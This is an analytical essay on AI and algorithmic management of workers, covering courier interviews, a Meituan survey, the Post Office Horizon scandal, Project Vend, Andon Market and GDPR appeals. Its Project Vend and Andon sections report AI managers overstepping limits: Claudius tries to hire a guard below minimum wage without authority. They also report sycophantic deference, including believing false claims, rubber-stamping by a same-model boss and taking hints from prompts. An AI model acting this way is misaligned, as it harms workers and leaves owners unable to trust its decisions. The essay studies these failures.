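| A restaurant kept a courier waiting for 20 minutes or more, and the customer complained about cold food | A lower rating for punctuality | That the restaurant had caused the delay | Duggan and colleagues |
| The app froze during a delivery, and the courier's complaint got an automatic reply | Lost pay | That the app had a fault | Duggan and colleagues |
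| A passenger left a phone in a taxi, and the driver searched the app for someone to tell | An hour's time | Where the customer's phone was | Erbil and Özbilgin |
| Couriers warned one another about a customer who falsely reported missing orders to get refunds | Little, if they avoided the customer | Who was committing fraud | Erbil and Özbilgin |

The fraud is the clearest example of a company losing useful information. The couriers knew which customer to watch for and posted warnings in a private Telegram group. One of them said the company wouldn't protect them from fraud, so they had to do it themselves. The platform could presumably have used the same warnings to stop paying the refunds.

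In the case of the cold food, the platform may already have had the facts. Delivery apps track couriers' locations, so the data could have shown that this courier had spent 20 minutes at the restaurant. If so, the company lost no information, and the rating was unjust because the system didn't take that data into account. The company could correct the rating without hearing from any couriers. Collecting far more complaints than it does now wouldn't necessarily make it treat couriers any better.

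Duggan and colleagues heard about similar group chats, in which couriers traded tips and warned one another about restaurants that treated them badly. This seems to conflict with the slogan experiment, where people working under an algorithm gave others less advice, but the slogan writers were strangers. Couriers who know one another may share information well without it ever reaching the company.

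Neither set of interviews shows how much of this a human manager would have prevented. A Turkish courier who used to work in a textile workshop remembered long hours with a supervisor "always standing over us". He thought delivery work was better in some ways, although he had nobody to ask when his score dropped. Erbil and Özbilgin also recruited participants through personal referrals because many workers were afraid to talk, and people who refer one another may share the same grievances.

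Duggan and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the silencing of couriers an "inevitable consequence" of using algorithms. A platform could keep its software and still employ people to answer the phone. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the silencing as a choice companies make in designing their systems, which fits the interviews better.

### Which tools go with silence

Some kinds of software may discourage people from speaking up while others encourage it. *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) reports a survey of 351 people, including couriers, station staff and administrators, at the local stations of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Unlike the couriers in the interviews, the respondents had human supervisors, meetings and suggestion boxes.

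The survey had three rounds, two weeks apart. First, employees rated how far software directed their methods, scheduled their work and breaks, monitored them and gave them feedback on results. Next, they rated how responsible they felt for improving things at work. Finally, supervisors rated how often the employees spoke up with suggestions.

Employees who reported more directing, scheduling or monitoring by software spoke up less (correlations of −0.40, −0.37 and −0.36, respectively), while those who reported more feedback spoke up more (0.28). If the ratings follow bell curves, the employee who reported more direction by software would speak up less than the other in about 63 of 100 random pairs, and the employee who reported more feedback would speak up more in about 59 of 100.

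The study attributes these results to how each tool affects the way employees see their role. Software that prescribes every step suggests to them that improving the work is somebody else's job, whereas feedback gives them a reason to think about what could be better. Employees who felt more responsible for improvement did speak up more. Not feeling responsible is therefore another reason for silence, besides fear and the belief that objecting is useless. For example, a cook whose app dictates when to start each dish may notice that the delivery time has changed but say nothing, assuming that the system has already allowed for it.

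Directing was also linked to a larger drop in responsibility among people who believe luck or other outside forces determine their careers. The coefficient was −0.74 for them, compared with −0.46 for people who believe results depend on their own efforts.

The mix of jobs could explain much of this. Couriers follow an app's instructions all day and are mostly out on the road. Administrators have fewer software instructions to follow and work at the station near the supervisor, where they have more chances to make suggestions that the supervisor remembers. The analysis controlled for age, sex, education, length of service and opinions of the software, but not for type of job. Comparing couriers only with other couriers would be a fairer test.

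Other features of the survey call for caution. Station managers handed out and collected the questionnaires, which may have affected the answers even though the researchers promised anonymity. Thirty-one of the 351 participants reported a doctorate, a surprisingly high number for delivery stations. The paper acknowledges that its design can't rule out reverse causation. For example, employees who like making suggestions may pay more attention to feedback.

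The result for feedback contrasts with the slogan study, in which evaluation by software made people less helpful. Both results could be right, because the slogan study measured help for colleagues, while supervisors at Meituan rated suggestions about the work. Scores may make colleagues compete with each other while also giving them a reason to impress their boss. If so, a company that tracked only employees' suggestions would miss the harm its scoring system did to cooperation between colleagues.

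### What platforms learn from workarounds

People who can't argue with a rule sometimes find a way around it. One courier told Duggan and colleagues that he waits until he is well on his way to the customer before telling the app he has left the restaurant. The app then records a faster delivery and a longer wait at the restaurant than actually occurred, so a platform that used these records to identify slow restaurants would be relying on false data.

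Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, asked managers about such tactics. In 2023 and 2024 they held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers included engineers, data scientists, and operations and public affairs staff.

They often discovered workarounds by luck. Because so many orders passed through the system, they had to wait for something odd in the data, such as a courier completing an implausible number of deliveries. One said a problem could take a week or two to show up. They then had to guess the cause, and might ask a restaurant whether the courier had really collected the order.

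Once managers understood a tactic, they usually blocked it. Some couriers had marked food as delivered without delivering it, so one platform began to require a two-digit code from the customer at the door. A manager said that the share of orders marked as delivered but never received then fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Managers also described new versions of the app that stop couriers from faking their locations, and regular face scans that stop them from sharing accounts. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers unwittingly test and repair the system that controls them, and that honest couriers are subject to the tighter controls too.

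Resistance can improve the system, but mainly by the company's own standards. Couriers on one platform had learned that if they kept rejecting an order, the fee would rise. The platform then capped fees at £45 and, if couriers were still refusing after 15 minutes, told the customer that no riders were available. Some couriers may have refused just to push up the fee, and others may have refused because the trip wasn't worth the first price, but the cap treats both the same way. A rejected order gives the platform no reason for the refusal, whereas a cook who complains to a supervisor that Friday is short-staffed can explain that the delivery has moved.

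Managers can also completely misread a refusal. One said that if couriers log off without notice, the company might think that a competitor is paying more. An announced strike is harder to misunderstand. Another manager said that no algorithm can fix a strike, because people have stopped working for a particular reason and the company has to find out what it is. At one platform, a special team meets protesting couriers to learn what they need.

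But the platforms could avoid learning much from strikes too, because a company that loses little money in a strike has little reason to ask why its couriers are angry. If too few riders are working, software can remove restaurants from the app so that customers place fewer orders. One manager called the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day "peanuts", estimating it at about 13,000, presumably in pounds.

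These accounts come from the managers themselves, and most of the people the researchers approached did not take part. Nobody has yet compared couriers' and managers' accounts of the same event on the same platform, which would show how often a workaround makes managers aware of the grievance behind it.

### Horizon: complaints that changed nothing

Surveys and interviews can cover ordinary working days, but case reports mostly reach the public because something went wrong. When a manager hears an objection and quietly corrects the schedule, the news doesn't cover it. Case reports therefore can't show how common failures are, since three reported failures could come from ten workplaces or ten thousand. A good case report can, however, trace a particular complaint to the point where it was lost.

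Horizon, the software in the British Post Office scandal, was an accounting system that the state-owned Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran many of the branches had to make up shortfalls in their accounts, and Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Horizon was neither AI nor a manager, and people decided what to do about its figures. The Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted, and courts convicted about a thousand people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

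Sub-postmasters called a helpline to report that the figures in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system were wrong, and many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. The High Court found in 2019 that the system let them settle a shortfall on screen but not dispute one.

Williams (2025), in the first volume of the *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*'s final report, concluded that some senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Many workers lost their savings, their businesses or their freedom, and Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The Post Office also lost warnings it badly needed, and compensation has since cost more than £1 billion.

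A sub-postmaster accused of a shortfall has an obvious motive to blame the software, just as a late courier has a motive to blame the restaurant. An honest sub-postmaster and a thief might both call to report a software fault, so one call proves little. Many calls from unconnected branches are much stronger evidence. A software fault would explain them, whereas it is hard to see why so many sub-postmasters would start stealing soon after getting a new computer system. But the organization can only act on this evidence if someone compares the calls and someone with authority is willing to draw the conclusion.

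The helpline failed in two of the ways an AI manager might. It connected callers to someone who couldn't correct the accounts, and it let the Post Office treat each caller as the only one with a complaint that many shared. The imaginary digest at the store, by contrast, dropped points that only one employee had made.

The sub-postmasters were already speaking up, so encouraging them to do so would have done nothing. A company that gives its AI manager a complaints line could repeat the mistake if it handles each complaint separately and assumes the software's record is true. Software that groups similar complaints might make the pattern easier to see, but some people at the Post Office already had reason to suspect the errors, and their unwillingness to act was a bigger problem than a lack of information.

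### Project Vend: a boss that rarely said no

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI manager with almost the opposite fault. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into absurd discounts. In the second, the companies added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

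Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than a hundred and approved about eight times as many.

The ratio doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient, since most of the requests could have been reasonable. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which is better evidence. A 20 percent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive.

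None of the four ways of suppressing disagreement explains this failure very well, because Claudius could send its boss as many messages as it liked. The two sometimes chatted all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". But both ran on the same underlying model, so they often had the same weaknesses. Like the second judge who copies the first, a chief executive of this kind appears to check Claudius's decisions, but its approval adds little evidence that they are right.

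The most useful objection came from a person. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash both liked the idea, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. Then another staff member told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts. Cash canceled the deal and apologized.

That looks like productive disagreement working as it should. The staff member could see what the agents were planning, knew something they had missed and had nothing to fear from correcting them. In another case, Claudius tried to hire someone as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

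But the agents gave way to bad arguments too. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, someone claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. When someone then suggested the name "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. If an AI manager accepts every objection, an owner can't tell from its acceptance which objections were correct.

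Procedures helped Claudius more than its boss did. Anthropic had Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering customers, and its quotes became more realistic. A company may be able to replace much disagreement by turning past arguments into a checklist. But a checklist for an office snack shop is unlikely to include a 1958 law about onions, so a person who happens to know about the law still needs a way to interrupt.

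The experiment is limited evidence about employees because the staff were mainly customers, many of whom enjoyed tricking the shop, and Claudius did not control their pay or hours. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. Newer models may know more about the law on onions, but two copies of the same model would probably still share any remaining gaps in knowledge.

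### Andon Market: a boss that forgot its own rule

Andon Labs later put an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of real employees. The company leased a shop in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the hours and hired the staff. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker for the first time, as reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

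The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna, an AI store manager, handled a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its rules and then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

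Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's fault was forgetting, and perhaps laxity, rather than harshness or a refusal to listen. The lab itself raised the missing objection, that Luna's conduct didn't match its policy.

The decision is hard to interpret because the lab's prompts strongly hinted at the answer. The lab asked the AI manager to reread its attendance rules, then asked whether a worker who was usually late still fit. A sycophantic model might have taken the hint without weighing the case. The lab also reviewed the recommendation it had prompted, so the review wasn't an independent check. The same problem matters when courts rule on automated dismissals.

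The Next Web does not report how the worker explained the lateness or whether colleagues had objected to it. If they had to cover for the late worker, they had a reason to complain and information that Luna could have used. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed all the employees to ask if someone could come in. An employee with a copy of the rota could have quickly corrected that mistake, but the article doesn't mention whether anyone tried.

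It does describe an occasion when an employee in the shop couldn't complete a sale. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline when two visitors from a psychiatry department in Boston tried to buy something in June. Nobody had given the employee permission to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, before their mugs arrived broken.

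The employee, Hayek's "man on the spot," could see what the customers wanted but had no authority to sell it to them. Even a perfect way to send objections to Luna would not have helped while Luna was offline. For problems like this, letting employees act without asking may help a company more than improving how they report problems to the software.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgment alone. The shop is therefore a poor guide to how freely people would speak to an AI that could take away their income. But Luna runs the shop largely by email and telephone, which should leave a record of much of what employees have told it. The lab may be able to use those records to count how often someone pointed out a mistake and how often Luna corrected it.

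## Ways to draw out objections before an AI manager decides

Once software has issued the Friday schedule, the cook can only ask for a change, and colleagues may already have made plans around their shifts. An objection is easier to act on while the schedule is still a draft. Five procedures could draw out objections at that stage.

| Procedure | Loss it addresses | What AI did in the closest studies |
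|---|---|---|
| Collecting judgments before showing the AI's | People echo the software's answer | Advised doctors, who decided |
| Asking for facts that only one person knows | No meeting brings the facts out | Guided discussions in which people decided |
| Showing the split and the minority's reasons | A summary leaves them out | Wrote summaries that led to no decision |
| Letting workers stop the process | Nobody with the power to act is listening | Nothing, since the practice comes from car factories |
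| Involving workers in the design | People fear the software or see no point in objecting | Measured work, while engineers decided what to change |

AI didn't make the final decision in any of these studies, so we can only infer that the procedures would work under an AI manager that does. Using an AI devil's advocate or instructing software agents to state any disagreement could supplement these procedures, but neither can supply a fact that only an employee knows.

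### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The company asks each person for an answer and a reason, and stores both. Only then does the software show its own answer, and people may revise theirs. At the restaurant, the app would ask how many cooks Friday needs before it displayed a recommended number. The stored answers would show who disagreed, even if everyone later went along with the software. (As Sinchaisri and Wang's model showed, delaying a forecast can also make reports more honest.)

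People who see the AI's answer first may stop admitting that they are unsure. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to give a judgment about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying participants for accurate answers raised the rate with AI advice only to 7 percent.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether it mattered when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's results. They checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the second group.

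Judging first made the radiologists more independent but not more accurate. The AI was right about 94 percent of findings, and the two groups of radiologists were right about 91 and 90 percent. Those who had judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, so they may have kept their independence partly by ignoring good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research, in which experts who decided first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

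A larger trial found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's analysis of a case either before or after giving their own. Doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they judged first, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did reliably better, by 8.9 points. Judging first took about a minute longer on cases that took ten or eleven minutes, but that difference could also be due to chance.

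These results probably understate what a company would gain, because the doctors and the AI had the same information about each case. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so the doctors had little to add. The cook, by contrast, knows about a delivery that the software has no record of.

The AI's judgment also needs protecting from the influence of people's answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who made their own judgment first then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of these cases, the list from its independent analysis still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it hadn't seen them.

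Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how doctors' notes affected the diagnoses listed by eight models in 21 configurations. Notes from a doctor who had considered the right diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it. Notes that left it out made them 5.4 points less likely to list it, on average, though the drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and practically zero for two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. A scheduling system could therefore receive the cook's report that the delivery has moved, but see how many staff the cook wants only after making its own estimate.

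People can still rely on the AI after judging for themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants' final estimates averaged about halfway between their own independent assessment and the AI's, whether or not the change made them more accurate. Participants seemed to move further toward the AI's estimate under time pressure.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn, as it did in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiments. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which mental-health professionals and students who had already made a diagnosis trusted an AI's recommendation more when it matched their own. The app could reduce this problem by asking the cook what has changed since last Friday before asking for a number.

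Finally, people may type anything into the first box because they know the AI's answer is coming. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that independent thought takes effort while following AI advice doesn't. In its experiment with 180 people, suitable incentives reduced overreliance. Without such incentives, more prompts to think may not help. *Who Does What?*, a review, notes that some measures meant to make people think harder have increased their bias toward the AI's answer, and that doctors can tire of alerts.

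### Delphi: asking again, anonymously

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members answer a questionnaire alone. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the members answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median as the group's answer.

Suppose an app asks five employees how many cooks Friday needs, and they answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7. If the app sends back only the median, 4, the person who said 7 has a reason to back down. If it also sends back that person's explanation, that the delivery now comes at five o'clock, the others have a reason to raise their estimates, and nobody has to contradict the supervisor.

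*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends including everyone's reasons in the feedback to forecasters. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who received averages or no feedback, but the forecasts they did change tended to be more accurate.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on 14 groups of students, who estimated figures of the kind found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. The average error was also larger when the first answers were more spread out. An owner could therefore use the spread to choose which estimates to check, much like the three judges' split votes.

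Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion and one in which it was less accurate. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in 12 studies and less accurate in two. These counts don't reflect the size of the differences, and researchers mostly tested simplified versions of the method on students.

Delphi is too slow for a weekly schedule, and people drop out between rounds. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites dropout rates above 90 percent in some studies. Further rounds can also lead people who were right to give in, and Rowe and Wright warn against using more rounds to force consensus when panelists have good reasons to disagree.

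Software could do the facilitator's work more cheaply. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also has language models play the experts. That may be useful for estimating risks from written evidence, but if the cook isn't on the panel, the delivery won't come up unless someone has already written about it.

### Asking for facts that only one person knows

If a company has stopped holding meetings, software can interview each employee about every option, check the important answers, and send everyone the full list of answers before anyone states a preference or the software recommends an option.

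The evidence on whether AI facilitation improves group decisions is mixed. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator drew out more facts, but groups chose no better. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports a better result from 138 groups of three, each choosing among three job candidates. The AI summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. With it, 52 of 92 groups picked the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 groups without it.

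The task may explain much of the difference. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, every member's sheet favored the same wrong city, while in the hiring experiment the sheets pointed to different candidates. Participants in the hiring experiment also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which made inconvenient facts harder to dismiss. The hiring experiment also used a newer AI model, GPT-5, which stepped in when it rated its help as useful enough instead of on a fixed schedule.

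Some of the improvement may not have come from new facts. A hiring group counted as successful only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In half the groups with AI, the system wrote to each member privately. These groups brought out an average of 1.9 of the six private facts about the best candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups in which the AI wrote to everyone brought out 2.3, yet the two versions succeeded equally often. The AI may have helped partly by persuading the last holdout, which would be harmful if the holdout was right.

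Employees may also prefer not to tell the software what they know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals completed simulated work tasks and then decided whether an organization could reuse the knowledge in them. They were less willing to allow reuse by AI systems than by human professionals, and they worried about losing control and being replaced. They expected to share more if they received credit and kept some control. Reporting a delivery time reveals little expertise, so this reluctance probably matters more when the software prompts a chef to explain how to plan a menu.

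Even employees who are willing to share objections will stop if nothing happens as a result. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes earlier research in which people liked telling an AI agent their frustrations about meetings, but the agent didn't change the behavior of those who talked too much.

### Showing the split beside the summary

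The software could show the owner the count of independent answers, such as six for Monday and two for Thursday, then the minority's reasons in their own words, and finally the summary.

Companies have good reason not to rely on the summary alone. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions and found that the models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. Having another model check the summary may not help much, because ordinary models' ratings of the summaries correlated only weakly with people's ratings, never above 0.4. The software could instead send the draft to the people in the minority so they can check that it includes their point. The study measured the quality of summaries, not whether an owner who sees the split makes better decisions.

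The count alone isn't enough either. At the store, the count would show a unanimous vote for Monday, so the screen would also need to list the facts against Monday, including those from people who voted for it.

The extra reading takes only a few minutes, but the procedure can reveal who wrote what. In a team of three, everyone can guess who wrote about the cold room. An owner in a hurry may also treat "six to two" as a reason not to read the two minority comments.

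### Letting workers stop the process

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull the andon cord without having to prove anything first. A light and a sound call a team leader, who comes to help. If the leader does nothing, or they can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point, the line stops.

A restaurant could give its staff a similar button on the draft schedule. Pressing it would alert a supervisor, and the software couldn't issue the schedule until the supervisor had dealt with the problem. Unlike the couriers' complaints, which got automatic replies, a cook's objection couldn't be ignored without delaying the schedule.

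A stop button can be worthwhile even if most stops are false alarms. Suppose each stop costs $30 of a supervisor's time and a badly staffed Friday costs $600. The button saves money if more than one press in 20 prevents a bad Friday.

None of the experiments described here tested such a button on an AI manager. Toyota uses the cord alongside many other practices, so we can't tell from its record how much the cord alone contributes. If the software counts presses against an employee's score, people will stop pressing, and if supervisors clear every alert without reading it, the button is no better than the couriers' complaint form. The button also needs a box for the reason, because stopping the schedule doesn't tell anyone that the delivery has moved.

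### Giving workers a part in the design

Before the software manages anyone, workers can also influence what it measures and what it may do. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) examines a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that was introducing sensors and AI to analyze how people moved and worked. Under German law, the works council, which represents employees, must approve technology that could monitor their performance.

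The council's IT committee examined the software, and four sites tested it. Management and the works councils then agreed that taking part would be voluntary and the data would stay anonymous, and that the company would not measure people during breaks or use the system to monitor individuals. Engineers also surveyed workers about machine faults, awkward workstations and waiting times before deciding what to measure.

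The company had a practical reason to seek consent. Process engineers reported that workers who distrusted the measurements left their sensors off, removed them from the measurement points or deliberately worked slowly. But the agreement didn't give workers a say in how the data was used. Engineers and local managers interpreted it and chose the changes, such as new packaging machines and racks, without holding workshops with the workers, some of whom called themselves "lab rats".

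The works council reduced workers' fear of monitoring, which was one reason for silence, but workers still couldn't object to the conclusions. A mechanic might know that a long wait on the chart came from a broken printer that week. To learn this, the company would have had to involve workers in the analysis as well as the negotiations. Krzywdzinski and colleagues urge employee representatives to push for such involvement.

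This is a single case, and the researchers didn't compare the company with a similar one that had no works council. They interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, but spoke to workers only informally. The process was also slow, because the company's engineers needed several years to learn to use the system independently. A small restaurant can't do anything on that scale, but it can ask its staff which facts the scheduling app has no field for.

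### When the time is worth spending

Companies buy AI managers partly to save time, and each of these procedures uses up some of that time. The gain from asking people is roughly the chance that they could spot a mistake, times the chance that the procedure gets them to point it out, times the part of the resulting loss that the company couldn't recover later. The more thorough procedures therefore make sense when the stakes are high, the information is scattered and the decision is hard to reverse. If any of these conditions is missing, the gain may be too small to justify the time.

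The invented figures below compare three cases. In each case, eight employees earn $18 an hour each, and the procedure prevents the whole cost of the mistake when it works.

| | Ten minutes each on a weekly schedule | Ten seconds each on a weekly schedule | Three hours each on opening a second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | $24 | $0.40 | $432 |
| Chance of a mistake that staff could spot | 2% | 2% | 10% |
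| Chance that asking brings it out | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of the mistake | $600 | $600 | $100,000 |
| Expected saving | $6 | $1.20 | $5,000 |

Based on these numbers, the restaurant should ask "Has anything changed this week?" on every draft, provide a stop button, and save the long questionnaire for the second branch.

If software applies the rule, it can mistake a contested decision for a routine one. The app would classify Friday's schedule as routine because nobody has recorded the new delivery time. The company could let any employee request the longer procedure, and could also use it on a small random sample of the decisions the app classifies as routine, to find out what the short question misses.

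### Planting errors to measure the loss

A company can't count the objections nobody makes, but it can create situations that call for one. Suppose a restaurant chain plants 40 harmless errors in draft schedules before introducing an AI manager and 40 more afterwards. One draft might give a shift to someone on vacation, and another might show last month's delivery time. The company corrects every error before the schedule takes effect.

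In this invented example, staff flag 26 of the first 40 errors and 10 of the second 40. Detection falls by 40 percentage points, from 65 percent to 25 percent. With so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly 20 to 60 points. The company can be fairly sure that detection fell, but not by how much. If a few alert employees did most of the flagging, the results are not independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

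In the closest experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The experiment shows that people can miss many planted errors, but the researchers didn't compare the readers' work before and after they began using an AI.

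Other changes could also explain a drop in detection at the restaurants. The second batch of errors may be harder to spot, experienced staff may have left, or December may be too busy for anyone to check a draft. The company can keep the batches similar in difficulty by drawing both at random from one list. To account for the other changes, it needs to compare the results with those from restaurants that keep their human schedulers. If detection there fell from 65 to 55 percent over the same months, the drop due to the AI manager would be about 30 points instead of 40. With 40 errors per period in those restaurants too, the interval would widen to roughly 1 to 59 points, so the company would need many more errors for a useful estimate.

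The restaurants may be no worse off with a lower detection rate. Suppose the human schedulers made ten real errors a month and staff caught 65 percent of them, leaving 3.5 uncaught. If the AI manager makes four and staff catch 25 percent, three go uncaught. Staff may have stopped checking because there is less to find. They could then miss a rare serious error, so the company should track the number and cost of real errors as well as the detection rate.

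The test also can't distinguish people who didn't notice an error from people who noticed and said nothing. The company could privately ask the employees on each schedule afterwards whether they had seen the error. If most had, it should find out whether they were afraid to speak up or thought it would be futile, and if few had, it should find out whether they still read the drafts.

Planting errors deceives people and wastes some of their time. Employees who discover a secret test may assume the next real error is also planted and ignore it, or they may resist, as the logistics workers did when they distrusted the sensors. The company should tell staff and their representatives in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which. The warning will make people more alert, but giving the same warning in both periods should reduce how much this distorts the comparison.

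The company should also publish results only for whole restaurants and never use them to judge individuals. It shouldn't plant errors that could hurt someone if the correction failed, such as a wrong allergy warning. Even a wrong shift in a draft schedule can cause harm if an employee sees it and cancels a doctor's appointment, so the company has to correct it quickly.

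## Appeals and human review after an AI manager has decided

Some mistakes get past every check on a draft decision, and many decisions take effect without being drafted first. Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a courier for three late orders, all delayed because the same restaurant kept the courier waiting. The suspension has already taken effect, so the courier can only appeal.

### What a working appeal needs

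To appeal, a courier first has to know that software made the decision, and why. The only reason one Turkish driver got for a two-day suspension was "suspicious activity", which is too vague to answer. Given a reason like "three late orders on Friday", a courier could ask the restaurant when it handed them over.

A courier's appeal has to reach someone who can lift the suspension and has time to investigate. A reviewer who must clear 40 appeals an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is barely enough to open the location record and too little to call the restaurant. The reviewer and the courier also need protection. If the company counts reversals against its reviewers, they will tend to uphold the software's decisions. If couriers believe complaining leads to worse orders, many will accept the loss of an evening's pay.

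A successful appeal may correct only one decision. The same restaurant may have delayed 30 other couriers who never appealed, and the rule that counts waiting time against couriers will lead to more suspensions. The reviewer therefore needs a way to pass the case to someone who can change the rule and reopen the other decisions it affected. Otherwise the company restores one account without learning about the fault in its software.

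### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, lists three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Where the safeguards apply, the person can still have a human intervene, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

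Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a clerk clicking "confirm" made a decision human, any company could avoid the rule. European guidelines prevent this by requiring a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's reviewers met that standard. On April 4, 2023, it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defense that software flagged possible fraud and two members of a risk team then made the decision, following protocols that required them to consider other facts as well.

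A lower court had found no fully automated decisions (EU Law Analysis, 2021), but the appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber's risk team worked remotely in Kraków, the company had not made the team members' qualifications clear, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing, according to TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

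A court can reasonably look for an interview, because a reviewer who reads only the software's file has only the information the software had and is likely to repeat its mistake. A conversation can bring out missing facts, such as the slow restaurant. But it can also be a formality if the interviewer has already decided.

The court also required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold everything. But the court applied this requirement only to solely automated decisions, and Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in decisions that a person formally makes. On the court's reading, a company may owe its workers less of an explanation if a person genuinely reviews its decisions.

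The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a dismissal recommendation that managers nearly always follow, though that is an inference from a case about loans.

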